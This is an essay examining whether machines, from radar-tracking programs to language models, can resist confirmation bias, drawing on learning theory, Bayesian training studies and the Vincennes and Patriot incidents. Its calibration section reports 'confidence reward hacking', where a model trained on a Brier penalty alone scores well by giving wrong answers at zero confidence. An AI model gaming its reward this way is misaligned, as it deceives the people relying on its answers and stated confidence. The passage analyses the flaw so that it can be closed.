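Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent gives the threat a probability of about 99%. Deviating then has an expected reward of at most 0.01, because it brings a reward only if the threat is false. The agent will follow the policy as long as it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing so. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the policy predicts only one binary digit in three correctly. The agent would do better by guessing at random, but it keeps to the policy.

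The agent's experience can't correct this. As long as the agent obeys, the threatening environment produces exactly what a normal one would, so every observation is equally likely in both, and the probability of the threat stays at 99% forever. The agent learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not what would happen if it disobeyed.

This impossibility result is the closest to confirmation bias because the agent's testing is one-sided. It keeps making observations that would be the same if its belief were false. But the agent doesn't misread what it sees, and given its prior, it is right not to take the risk. Such a threat is sometimes real, and an agent that tested it would not survive.

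Leike and Hutter prove that some priors are dogmatic, but not that all are. They call the dogmatic priors they construct unnatural, though they also find that nobody has satisfactorily defined a natural prior. They argue that the problem affects not only AIXI but Bayesian agents that learn from reward in general, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to further cases. However, a threat about the future can't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward, and some agents that plan far ahead learn the best policy in environments where they can always recover from mistakes.

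The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. An agent that was 99% sure of the threat would then occasionally disobey and find out whether the threat was real. But exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring agent that is guaranteed to succeed eventually has to take actions that it knows are very likely to have extremely bad results.

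A warship faces a similar choice. If its program treated waiting as fatal and always fired at approaching aircraft, it would never learn how many of them would have flown past. It could find out by waiting, but that would risk the ship. Records from other ships, or simulations, would be safer evidence if the designers could trust them.

### A pattern for every program to miss

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a different argument in 1963 to show that there is no perfect learning machine. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, examines whether later work escapes it. Take any program that reads a sequence of ones and zeros and gives a probability for the next digit. Someone who has a copy of the program can build a sequence that defeats it:

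1. Calculate the probability that the program gives to a 1.
2. If this is above 50%, make the next digit 0. Otherwise, make it 1.
3. Add the digit to the sequence and repeat.

The program never gives the correct digit a probability above 50%. Yet the sequence follows an exact rule, so another program could predict it perfectly.

For example, Laplace's rule estimates the chance of a 1 as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ ones in $n$ digits. It follows from treating every frequency of ones as equally likely at the start, which may sound like a neutral assumption. The rule first gives a 1 a probability of 50%, so the sequence begins with 1. The estimate rises to 67%, so the next digit is 0. It returns to 50%, so the next is 1, and then rises to 60%, so the next is 0. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. A child would soon see the pattern, but the rule uses only the number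 of ones and zeros, not their order.

A designer could add a check for alternating digits. The program would then predict this sequence, but the same three steps would produce another that it could not predict.

Putnam's argument shows that no method a computer can carry out will eventually learn every pattern that a computer could generate. A method that grew out of Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s does learn every such pattern, but a computer can only approximate, from below, the probabilities that the method assigns to sequences. Sterkenburg shows that we also can't call the method universal on the grounds that it does at least as well as every other method of that kind. To predict the next digit, it has to divide one of these probabilities by another, and a computer can't approximate the result from below. If we widen the class of methods to include such predictions, Putnam's argument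 shows that no method in the wider class is universal.

Putnam thought scientists could do better because they accept and reject theories as people propose them. Sterkenburg replies that this procedure finds the right pattern only if somebody proposes it, just as a Bayesian program finds it only if it is on the program's list of hypotheses.

Like the no-free-lunch theorems, Putnam's argument proves that a bad case exists, but not that it will occur in practice. Aircraft movements aren't normally planned to defeat a particular program, but an enemy with a copy of the software might try to do this, so the argument matters more for a weapon than for, say, a weather forecast. The argument also doesn't show that the program would keep its estimate despite new evidence, since in the bad case Laplace's rule changes its estimate after every digit and is still never right.

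### Too little time to reason correctly

Real machines also have limited time and memory. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a situation can combine in more than a billion ways, and 300 can combine in about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Some problems have shortcuts, but exact Bayesian reasoning is often impossible in practice, so designers have to use approximations.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this point to people using bounded optimality, an idea from AI research. A program is bounded-optimal for a computer if no other program the computer could run would perform better. Human thinking might be close to optimal in the same sense, given the brain's limits, even where it departs from logic or probability theory. In a summary of his thesis, Lieder (2020) redefines human rationality as the best possible use of limited time and computing power.

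Time limits can make it reasonable to stop looking at evidence. Suppose a program loses 100 points for a wrong decision and one point for the delay of reading another report. If it is 90% sure, a report that settled the matter would prevent an average loss of 10 points, so the program should read it. If it is 99.5% sure, even a perfect report would prevent an average loss of only half a point, so it should stop. Stopping might look to an observer like Arkin's "premature cognitive closure".

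But the program has to be right about how sure it should be. If scenario fulfillment had raised its confidence from 90% to 99.5%, the same calculation would have made it stop before it found the mistake. The argument also covers only evidence that takes resources to obtain or process, so it doesn't justify distorting a report the program has already read.

An approximation can also favour existing beliefs directly. In the radar example, seeing the aircraft climb should lower the probability of an attack from 69% to 31%. Suppose a program starts from its old estimate and closes half of the remaining gap at each step of its calculation. It will reach 50% after one step, about 41% after two and 36% after three. If a deadline allows only one step, the program will give the climb too little weight, even without stress. This neglect results from a shortage of time combined with the decision to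 start from the old estimate. A program that started elsewhere would make different errors, which need not favour the old estimate.

One objection to explaining biases this way is that researchers can make almost any bias look optimal if they choose a person's goals, costs and limits after seeing the behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths want the limits to be based on findings from psychology and neuroscience. That would help, but researchers often don't know the limits precisely.

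Finding the best use of limited resources can also be harder than the original problem. A mind that had to work this out each time would have no time left for the problem itself. Evolution or learning might have found the best use in advance, but evolution only has to produce minds that are good enough to survive, so they may not be optimal.

The case that confirmation bias results from limited computing power is indirect. Lieder and Griffiths list it among the biases that researchers have explained by differences between laboratory tasks and ordinary life, or between people's goals and what the experimenter intended. Neither explanation depends on limited computing power. So even if many biases result from making the best use of limited time, it doesn't follow that confirmation bias does.

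Bounded optimality is also a weak recommendation for a machine, because the best program for a slow enough computer could still misidentify one aircraft in ten. Psychologists can't redesign the brain, but an engineer can install a faster processor, reduce the number of facts the program considers, or decide not to let the program make the decision at all.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Every learner needs inductive bias, which is a set of assumptions. This does not mean that every learner must have confirmation bias, because the word "bias" there has a different sense, a mistake in handling evidence.

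A reasoner can rely on assumptions without having confirmation bias. The radar example assumed a list of two hypotheses, a prior and a table of likelihood ratios, all of which could be wrong. But a program that applied those ratios would give each report the weight its assumptions required, whichever hypothesis it favoured at the time. A program with the same assumptions that ignored the climb would have confirmation bias.

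Even Bayes' rule requires an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the output of a Bayesian algorithm is undefined without a prior. A machine that avoided confirmation bias by following Bayes' rule would therefore still have to make assumptions beyond the data.

The distinction isn't always clear, because designers can build a favoured belief into the assumptions. Suppose they wrongly assume that attackers climb as often as airliners. A climb then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a program that applies Bayes' rule and follows its model perfectly will ignore the climb, with the same result as neglect. Someone therefore has to check both that the program is consistent with its model and that the likelihood ratios match how often real airliners and attackers climb.

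### What is left of "invulnerable"

These results show that no machine can learn without assumptions and that no computer program can eventually discover every pattern a computer could generate. A machine isn't guaranteed to escape every false belief, because the truth may be missing from its hypotheses or its actions may never produce the evidence it needs. It also isn't guaranteed to solve every inference problem exactly before a deadline.

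The theorems don't rule out the weakest reading of Arkin's claim, that a robot can lack the human causes of scenario fulfillment. They also leave open whether a robot could be resistant to it, because they concern all possible worlds or the worst possible prior, whereas a test of resistance concerns the situations in which people intend to use the robot.

For a narrow enough fault, even strict invulnerability may be possible. Suppose a radar program receives only two reports, each with three possible values: the military code is present, absent or unknown, and the aircraft is climbing, descending or unknown. There are nine possible inputs. An engineer could compare the program's answer with Bayes' rule for all nine and prove that, given its table of ratios, it never neglects or distorts a report. (This assumes that the hardware works.)

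The proof would not show that the ratios are accurate, that the list of hypotheses is complete, or that the equipment correctly detects whether the aircraft is climbing. Aboard the Vincennes, such a program would have given the false military code full weight, but it would have lowered its estimate of the odds of an attack when the aircraft climbed.

The limits apply to people too. A radar operator also generalises from assumptions, overlooks possibilities and runs out of time. The theorems therefore don't show whether a robot would misread contrary evidence less often than a human crew would, and Arkin's argument depends on that comparison.

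## What would make a machine resistant to confirmation bias, and how could that be shown?

Engineers can't guarantee that a machine will escape every false belief, but they can design against particular ways of mishandling evidence. The failures of filters, driverless cars and language models suggest six requirements:

| Requirement | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Keep several hypotheses open, including "none of these" | Growing certain of the least bad answer when the truth isn't on the list |
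| Judge each piece of evidence without seeing the current conclusion | Neglecting or distorting evidence that doesn't fit |
| Keep the raw data and a record of where they came from | Counting one report several times, or discarding reports that matter later |
| Monitor prediction errors, and widen the uncertainty when they are too large | Confidence so high that new readings hardly count |
| Choose observations that could refute the leading hypothesis | Tests that would come out the same if a rival were true |
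| Wait while a cheap, decisive check remains | Acting on a false belief that one look would have corrected |

### Leaving room for "none of these"

The program that misclassified a patrol plane as an attacker had only two hypotheses. Suppose its designers add "none of these" and give it a starting probability of 1 in 1,000. Bayes' rule also requires a probability for each observation under the new hypothesis. One simple choice is to treat every probability that a radar sweep shows a climb, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Every number of climbs in 100 sweeps, from 0 to 100, then has the same probability, 1 in 101.

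The patrol plane climbed on 60 sweeps. An attacker would produce exactly 60 climbs about four times in ten billion, so "none of these" ends up about 50,000 times as probable as "attacker". If the aircraft were an attacker and climbed on 30 sweeps, the evidence would favour "attacker" over "none of these" by about nine to one, and the correct identification would stand.

This also limits excuses, because a program that generates a new explanation after seeing the evidence has to take that explanation's starting probability out of the 1 in 1,000.

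However, the program would be slow to adopt the extra hypothesis, "none of these". After six climbs in ten sweeps, the odds would still be about 200 to 1 in favour of "attacker". Giving "none of these" a larger starting probability would speed this up, but the program would then abandon more correct identifications.

### Keeping the conclusion away from the evidence

One part of a program can estimate how probable a report is under each hypothesis, without access to the current odds, while another part multiplies those odds by the ratio of the probabilities. On the noisy circuit, the first part would pass on the ratio of 3.1 in favour of an airliner. The suspicion of an attack would affect only the prior, so it wouldn't also cause the program to treat the report as probably an error.

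Hiding the conclusion from an ordinary program only means withholding a number, but it is harder with a language model because the conclusion is often in the text it is reading. Asking about the evidence first isn't enough. When Sadhu and colleagues did that, one model became much worse at recognising facts that weakened a conclusion, though their question still named the conclusion. A stricter design would send each report to a fresh copy of the model that had never seen the conclusion.

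A fresh copy also lacks useful context. An airliner leaving an airport is likely to be both climbing and in an air corridor, so someone who already knows it is in the corridor should give the climb less weight. The designers therefore have to show the judge the earlier evidence that bears on a report, but not the program's conclusions from it.

### Recording where each report came from

A program can store each report with its time, its original sensor and everyone who passed it on, and then count reports from the same origin only once. In the radar example, when three people repeat one military code, counting it once gives a probability of 69%, while counting each repetition as separate evidence gives 99.9%. The program should also record searches that found nothing, since they are evidence too.

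The accidents offer some support for this. Aegis avoided the false military code because it stored only codes it could match to a track, and Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. But neither case isolates the effect of keeping records.

Storing reports takes few resources, but it is often hard to know whether two reports are independent. If two operators had read the code from separate equipment, treating their reports as one would leave the probability of an attack at 69% when it should be about 98%. Two sensors that look independent can also share a fault.

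### Noticing when predictions fail

A tracking filter predicts each reading and how large the prediction error is likely to be. If the filter's assumptions are right, the squared error divided by the predicted variance should average 1.

For the aircraft that began to climb after 50 level readings, the first three values are 1.0, 3.8 and 8.5, which add up to 13.3. If the assumptions were correct, the sum of three such values would exceed 11.3 only one time in a hundred. A monitor with that limit would raise an alarm at the third reading, just before the gate began to reject everything.

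Suppose the program responds by raising the variance of its estimate to equal that of the measurements. The gain for the next reading then rises from 1/54 to 1/2, and the gate widens from about 3.0 units to 4.2, so it accepts the fourth reading, which is 3.9 units away. A fixed gain of 0.5 would also let the estimate follow the climb, but the estimate would be less steady throughout the level flight because the gain would always be high, whereas the monitor raises it only after an alarm.

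About one in a hundred sets of three readings will exceed the limit by chance, and the false alarm will make the filter loosen its estimate unnecessarily. An enemy who could inject false readings could deliberately trigger the same response.

### Choosing a check, and waiting for it

Suppose a crew is 69% sure that an aircraft is hostile and has time for one check. Acting on its best guess now would carry a 31% chance of error. Asking a colleague who heard the same code report would leave this at 31%, because the colleague would agree whatever the aircraft was. Checking the altitude would reduce it to 19%. A program can make this calculation for every available check and choose the one that lowers the chance of error most.

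Simple instructions can push a language model in the same direction. Jhaveri and colleagues used them to raise success at finding hidden rules from 42% to 56%. But the calculation scores a check using only the hypotheses on the program's list, so a check that could only reveal an unlisted possibility would score zero. A careful designer would therefore also have the program run some routine checks, whether or not they seemed useful.

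The same numbers can be used to decide when to wait. If the two mistakes are equally bad, checking the altitude is worthwhile unless the delay would raise a real attacker's chance of hitting the ship by about 20 percentage points or more. Aboard the Vincennes, the air warfare adviser's own console would have shown him the climb. The Cruise taxi could have stayed where it was until a remote assistant looked.

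Waiting adds risk when the danger is real, as Uber's one-second delay in braking showed. A rule that always waited for one more check would never act, so any check must be quick and likely to establish whether the danger is real.

### Teaching a model by Bayesian example

Engineers can write these requirements into an ordinary program, but a language model's handling of evidence comes largely from training. Qiu, Sha and colleagues trained language models to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule (*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025).

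In one game, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated customer in each of five rounds, and after each recommendation it learns which flight the customer preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model has to work out from the customer's choices what the customer cares about. There are 624 kinds of customer, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly. After five rounds, that program picks the right flight 81% of the time.

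Most of the language models barely improved after the first round. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 37% after one round and 37% after five, and random guessing would score 33%. This is neglect of evidence, though not necessarily in favour of an earlier belief.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three models on examples of good play, one set from an "oracle" that always recommended the right flight and the other from the Bayesian program, whose early recommendations were often wrong. Training on the program's guesses worked better. This makes sense, because an oracle that is right in the first round uses information nobody could have inferred yet, so a model that imitates it may learn to commit to an answer without evidence.

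The training examples were all about flights, but the gains carried over to hotels and to online shopping:

| | Flights, before → after | Hotels, before → after | Shopping, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 76% | 37% → 66% | 54% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% → 75% | 41% → 65% | 59% → 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 68% | 36% → 59% | 43% → 69% |

(The figures after training are for the models that imitated the Bayesian program. Oracle training came in between every time.)

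The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, so the shopping results are better evidence of a general skill. The shopping task uses real product descriptions, for which an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write. However, all three tasks involve guessing a customer's preferences.

People who played the assistant's part with a subset of the simulated customers scored 47% after five rounds. The trained models did much better. Arkin's argument depends on this kind of comparison between people and machines, although choosing flights is very different from identifying aircraft while under attack.

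The trained models also did better than the exact Bayesian program when the customers were real people. People don't always choose what they say they prefer, and the program didn't account for this. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, the program checks only whether each set of preferences is compatible with a choice, so one careless choice could permanently rule out the customer's true preferences. A rough imitation of Bayes' rule can therefore do better than exact use of the rule when the exact version relies on wrong assumptions.

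### What the training changes inside a model

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the trained models, mainly Gemma, more closely in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026). The version trained on Bayesian examples matched the Bayesian program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version. When three of the customer's five choices were random, both versions agreed with the program significantly less often.

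They also tested whether the model's recommendations depended on its beliefs about the customer. They estimated those beliefs from the network's internal activity, then altered it to insert a different belief. If the model used the belief, its recommendation should change exactly when the Bayesian program's would. On this test, where chance is about 50%, the Bayesian-trained model scored 77% and the answer-trained model 52%.

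Finally, they extracted the estimated beliefs from each model and used an exact formula to choose the flight based on them. Agreement with the Bayesian program rose from 69% to 78% for the answer-trained model, but only from 84% to 86% for the other model. The answer-trained model evidently contained useful information that it had not used, much as GPT-5-mini could describe a fact as weakening a conclusion and still give the same conclusion.

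Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian-trained model is still "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker". Their result also supports using a network to interpret the evidence and an explicit formula to make the decision, which is only possible where someone can write the formula down.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Another approach is to reward a model for stating accurate probabilities. This requires a proper scoring rule, under which stating a probability other than one's actual estimate never improves the expected score.

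A common example is the Brier score. If a model says that its answer has a probability $q$ of being right, its penalty is $(1-q)^2$ when the answer is right and $q^2$ when it is wrong. If the true probability is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the probability the model states. The squared term is smallest when $q = p$, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model states its actual chance of being right. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it states 70%, but 0.30 if it states 100%.

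When this penalty is used alone, a model can avoid it entirely by giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and report that it can arise on practical datasets.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) closes the loophole by giving the model one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. If the model honestly states its probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$. The model therefore scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating an honest probability.

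The logarithmic scoring rule is also proper, but it doesn't work this way. A model scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Even with an extra point for a correct answer, a model that is 50% sure expects $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or about −0.19. It could score higher, almost zero, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a tiny confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several paragraphs, to compare their reward with the usual one, which counts only correct answers. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. This error was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the usual one, while accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the errors were 0.21 and 0.46, so much of the benefit carried over, but an average gap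 of 21 percentage points is still large.

Good calibration doesn't show that a model uses contrary evidence. In the radar example, an observer who never looked at the altitude could say "69% hostile" every time and be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is more informative:

| What the observer does with the altitude | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.21 |
| Counts descents but ignores climbs | 0.19 |
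| Uses it correctly | 0.15 |

So a proper scoring rule penalises the biased observer only slightly, and it gives him a better score than someone who ignores the altitude. Training might not remove such a bias if contrary evidence is rare in the examples. Designers would need to include many cases in which a well-supported first impression turns out to be false.

Training can also fail to produce good reasoning even when the scoring rule makes it optimal. *Everything Is Prediction* points out that language models already learn to predict the next piece of text under the logarithmic rule, which is a proper scoring rule, yet real models only partly pass tests of the martingale property and of indifference to order.

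Tan and colleagues also design proper rules that penalise overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, or the reverse, and find that the trained models tend to err in the direction that is penalised less. A designer who worried more about false certainty than hesitation could choose a rule that penalises overconfidence more.

### Steering a model from the inside

Researchers have also tried to reduce bias without retraining. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a method called activation steering on two large models. They gave the models pairs of prompts, one encouraging a bias and the other discouraging it, and averaged the difference in internal activity between the two. They then subtracted a multiple of that average from the models' activity while the models answered questions. They report that this reduced the proportion of biased answers by 26% to 32%.

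This result is much weaker than it sounds. The benchmark does not include confirmation bias. Steering in random directions worked about as well, with no statistically significant difference in any of eight comparisons, so the benefit may come from disturbing the network rather than from removing a bias. In preliminary tests, steering at a strength of 1 or more also made the answers to simple factual questions entirely wrong.

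Huang and colleagues say that Llama kept its abilities, but they checked this at a steering strength of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5% to 9%. The large reductions in bias used strengths of 1.6 to 3. When they steered Qwen against errors of judgment such as anchoring, it lost an average of 19 percentage points across 25 benchmarks.

Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, combine several differently steered versions of one model instead of choosing a single setting. Their target is a model's tendency to accept what a question presupposes. For example, "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful?" invites a different answer from "What evidence challenges the view that MSG is harmful?" The method has four steps:

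1. Compare the model's internal activity on a few such pairs of prompts to find a direction that separates them.
2. Run versions of the model steered along this direction by different amounts, from −3 to 3.
3. Give each version a weight based on how closely the prompt's activity aligns with the direction.
4. Average the versions' predictions for the next piece of text using those weights.

The choice of weights matters. In one test with Llama, at least one version was right for about 70% of the questions, compared with roughly 35% for the ordinary model, but no single setting was right for every question. Weighting every version equally did badly.

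Kim and Torr asked each question in one neutral and two slanted forms, and measured how often a model answered all three correctly. On questions about common misconceptions, that share rose from 30% to 59% for Mistral and from 4% to 23% for Llama. But on a broad set of exam questions, Llama's share fell from 59% to 50%. They tested three small models and left multi-step reasoning to future work.

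Models did worse on the questions about misconceptions when four copies debated the answers. Mistral's score fell from 30% to 12%. Copies that share a mistake may reinforce it, and treating their agreement as four separate opinions counts the same opinion repeatedly. Debate isn't always harmful, though. When He and colleagues had pairs of copies debate forecasts, they found no significant entrenchment.

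### The cost of changing one's mind easily

A system that readily abandons its beliefs is easier to mislead, by noise or by an enemy. If one attacker in ten sends a perfect civilian signal to pass as an airliner, that signal can favour "airliner" by at most 10 to 1, even if every airliner sends it.

The same disguise might include a civilian code, a place in an air corridor and a steady climb. Together, these signs would still favor a civilian flight over an attack by at most 10 to 1. A program that gave each sign a ratio of 5 to 1 and multiplied the ratios would get 125 to 1. Starting from even odds, it would put the chance of an attack below 1% when it should be at least 9%.

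The rate of deception can also change, because an enemy who learned how much weight a program gave to a climb could order every attacker to climb. The designers could respond by giving climbs less weight, but the program would then take longer to recognise a real airliner. No fixed weight works well both on a peaceful day and against an enemy who has studied the program.

Tests for confirmation bias should include trials in which the contrary evidence is false, because a program that always accepted the latest report would pass every trial in which that evidence was true. Testers should report how often the program rejects true evidence and how often it accepts false evidence.

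### Tests that hold the evidence fixed

To show that a machine is resistant, testers can keep the evidence the same and vary things that shouldn't affect how the machine weighs it.

The tester shuffles the order of the reports and checks that the final probability stays the same, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did with the flight choices. This works only if the order carries no information. It would not work for reports that an aircraft climbed and then descended, because reversing them would describe a different situation.

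An officer might frame the same question as "Is the F-14 still closing?" or "Is the aircraft still closing?" To test for framing effects, the tester should count how often the machine is right under every wording, as Kim and Torr did, because averages can hide these effects. Llama's accuracy on questions about misconceptions looked fairly steady, at 49% for the neutral wording and 52% and 43% for the two slanted ones, but it was right under all three only 4% of the time. If the three results had been independent, chance alone would have produced about 11%.

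To distinguish a strong prior from confirmation bias, a tester can give the machine different starting information followed by the same report. The final probabilities should differ, but the report should change the odds by the same factor each time. If an airliner is five times as likely as an attacker to be climbing, a report of a climb should lower a 69% chance of attack to 31% and a 10% chance to about 2%. A machine that went from 10% to 2% but only from 69% to 60% would be giving contrary evidence too little weight when it already suspected an attack.

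Testers can put a computer under stress, even though it feels no fear, by shortening its deadline, adding noise to its sensors, making it follow many aircraft at once or filling its memory with hours of earlier messages. Less information should lower its confidence but should not make it favour its earlier conclusion.

These tests require the machine to state probabilities, and they need a known likelihood ratio to show whether it gives evidence the right weight. When the ratio is unknown, the Martingale Score from He and colleagues can still detect systematic drift towards existing beliefs.

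A human crew should take the same tests. If people fail 5% of the time and the machine 2%, testers would need about 600 independent trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

### What a clean record proves

If a machine passes all 300 trials in a test, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time, because a machine with a true failure rate of 1% would have only a $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%, chance of passing them all. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

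The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 consist of ten scenarios with 30 small variations each, and the machine always handles variations of the same scenario alike, the testers effectively have only ten trials. A perfect record in ten trials is compatible with a failure rate of 26%. Developers can also spoil a test by fixing each failure and running the same trials again, because the machine may then pass only the cases they fixed. They need new trials after every important change.

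The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. A machine that passed 300 trials in clear weather might fail often in the unusual atmospheric conditions that carried the false code to the Vincennes. Even a machine that fails in only 1% of situations may fail every time it faces an enemy who can find and create those situations.

### What formal verification can guarantee

If a program combines evidence by an explicit formula, engineers could prove that it has useful properties for every input. For example, they could prove that the order of the reports never affects the result, that the program counts each recorded source only once, that the part judging evidence never receives the current odds, and that no hypothesis on the list ever reaches a probability of exactly zero.

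These guarantees depend on their assumptions. If the program labels two copies of one report as separate sources, it will count the report twice without violating the proof. Someone would still have to check the ratios and the sensors.

Proving such things about a large neural network is much harder. It has too many possible inputs to check one by one, and "misreads an airliner" is hard to define in terms of radar signals. Engineers can sometimes prove that small changes to a particular input won't change the output, but such a proof wouldn't cover a contrary report, which is a large and meaningful change.

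A hybrid design would allow a partial proof. A network could estimate the likelihood ratio of each report, and a small, verified program could limit each ratio to between 1/10 and 10 before combining them. Engineers could then prove that no single report can move the odds of an attack from 1:9 to 9:1, because that requires a factor of 81.

The limit would also delay justified corrections. If the program were 99.9% confident of an attack, even perfect evidence of an airliner from three independent sources would only bring the odds to about even. Engineers could prove that the program would respond this way, but they would need trials to find out whether the network recognised the evidence.

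## Does a less biased machine lead to less biased decisions when people use it?

Reducing a machine's bias improves decisions only if people follow the machine when it is right and notice when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook contrary information. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output even when it deserves trust.

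### Advice on identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for both failings in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and university-educated, who had taken part in the same experiment three years earlier. It had four steps:

1. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the wings, wing tips and tail, and practised five times.
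2. They then classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.
3. After most of their answers, an adviser suggested an identification. The researchers described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Whether the advice was right was random.
4. Participants kept their answer or changed it.

In the easier trials, participants could check the advice against the picture. The public switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9.0% of these trials and the cadets in 3.9%. But those percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right, because the trial count is about what one would expect for all the easier trials with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and background in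 AI.

They count a trial as algorithm aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not switch, which describes 45.1% of the public's trials and 44.4% of the cadets'. These trials probably include many in which the participant had already given the right answer. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

Some of the automation bias may be ordinary deference to an adviser. The cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a person. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser's testing was described as extensive and 4.6% when it was described as unfinished. The description made little difference to how often the public switched.

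Military education may explain the cadets' better results, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also better at the task. They scored 77% during practice, while the public scored 52%, which is close to guessing. The difference in results remained after adjusting for this. The groups also took part three years apart, and neither was under attack.

The paper cites the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, on the grounds that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as an airliner. Aegis did not identify it as one, although it did accurately record that the plane was climbing, which the crew overlooked.

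### When a better machine gets less scrutiny

Making a machine more reliable can increase automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

In a hypothetical example, a machine is wrong in 10% of cases and its operators catch 70% of its mistakes, so 3% of final decisions are wrong. Engineers then reduce the machine's error rate to 4%, but the operators now check so rarely that they catch only 10% of its mistakes. As a result, 3.6% of final decisions are wrong, slightly more than before the machine improved.

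People can also give a machine too little weight while checking it too little. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants underused the AI's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, yet they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in the experiment was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction.

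Using such a policy to identify aircraft would require the machine's confidence to be justified. A machine prone to scenario fulfillment would be most confident in some of the cases where a person most needed to intervene.

Experts don't necessarily use a machine well. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not, on average, improve the performance of professional radiologists.

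### The Patriot shootdowns

Unlike in the Vincennes case, machines made the false classifications in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and people failed to overrule them. Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains what happened:

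1. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world and not just the known threat from Iraq.
2. The crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them.
3. The crew sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself, and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had probably lost power without its crew knowing, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for another signal that coalition aircraft used.
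4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules allowed.

The operators had a poor basis for disagreeing with the computer. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and the equipment that would have shown them more of the airspace was still on its way from the United States. The lack of a reply was also one of the features the computer used to classify missiles, so if the crew took it as confirmation of the computer's classification, they counted the same evidence twice.

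After this accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before the system fired. But on 2 April, as The Register (2004) reported, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the safeguard failed. Electromagnetic interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that the batteries prepare. But they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the Patriot missile approached the supposed target, its seeker looked for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

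Nine enemy ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, making nearly a third of its alarms false. A crew trained to trust every alarm would have ignored how rare real attacks were compared with friendly flights.

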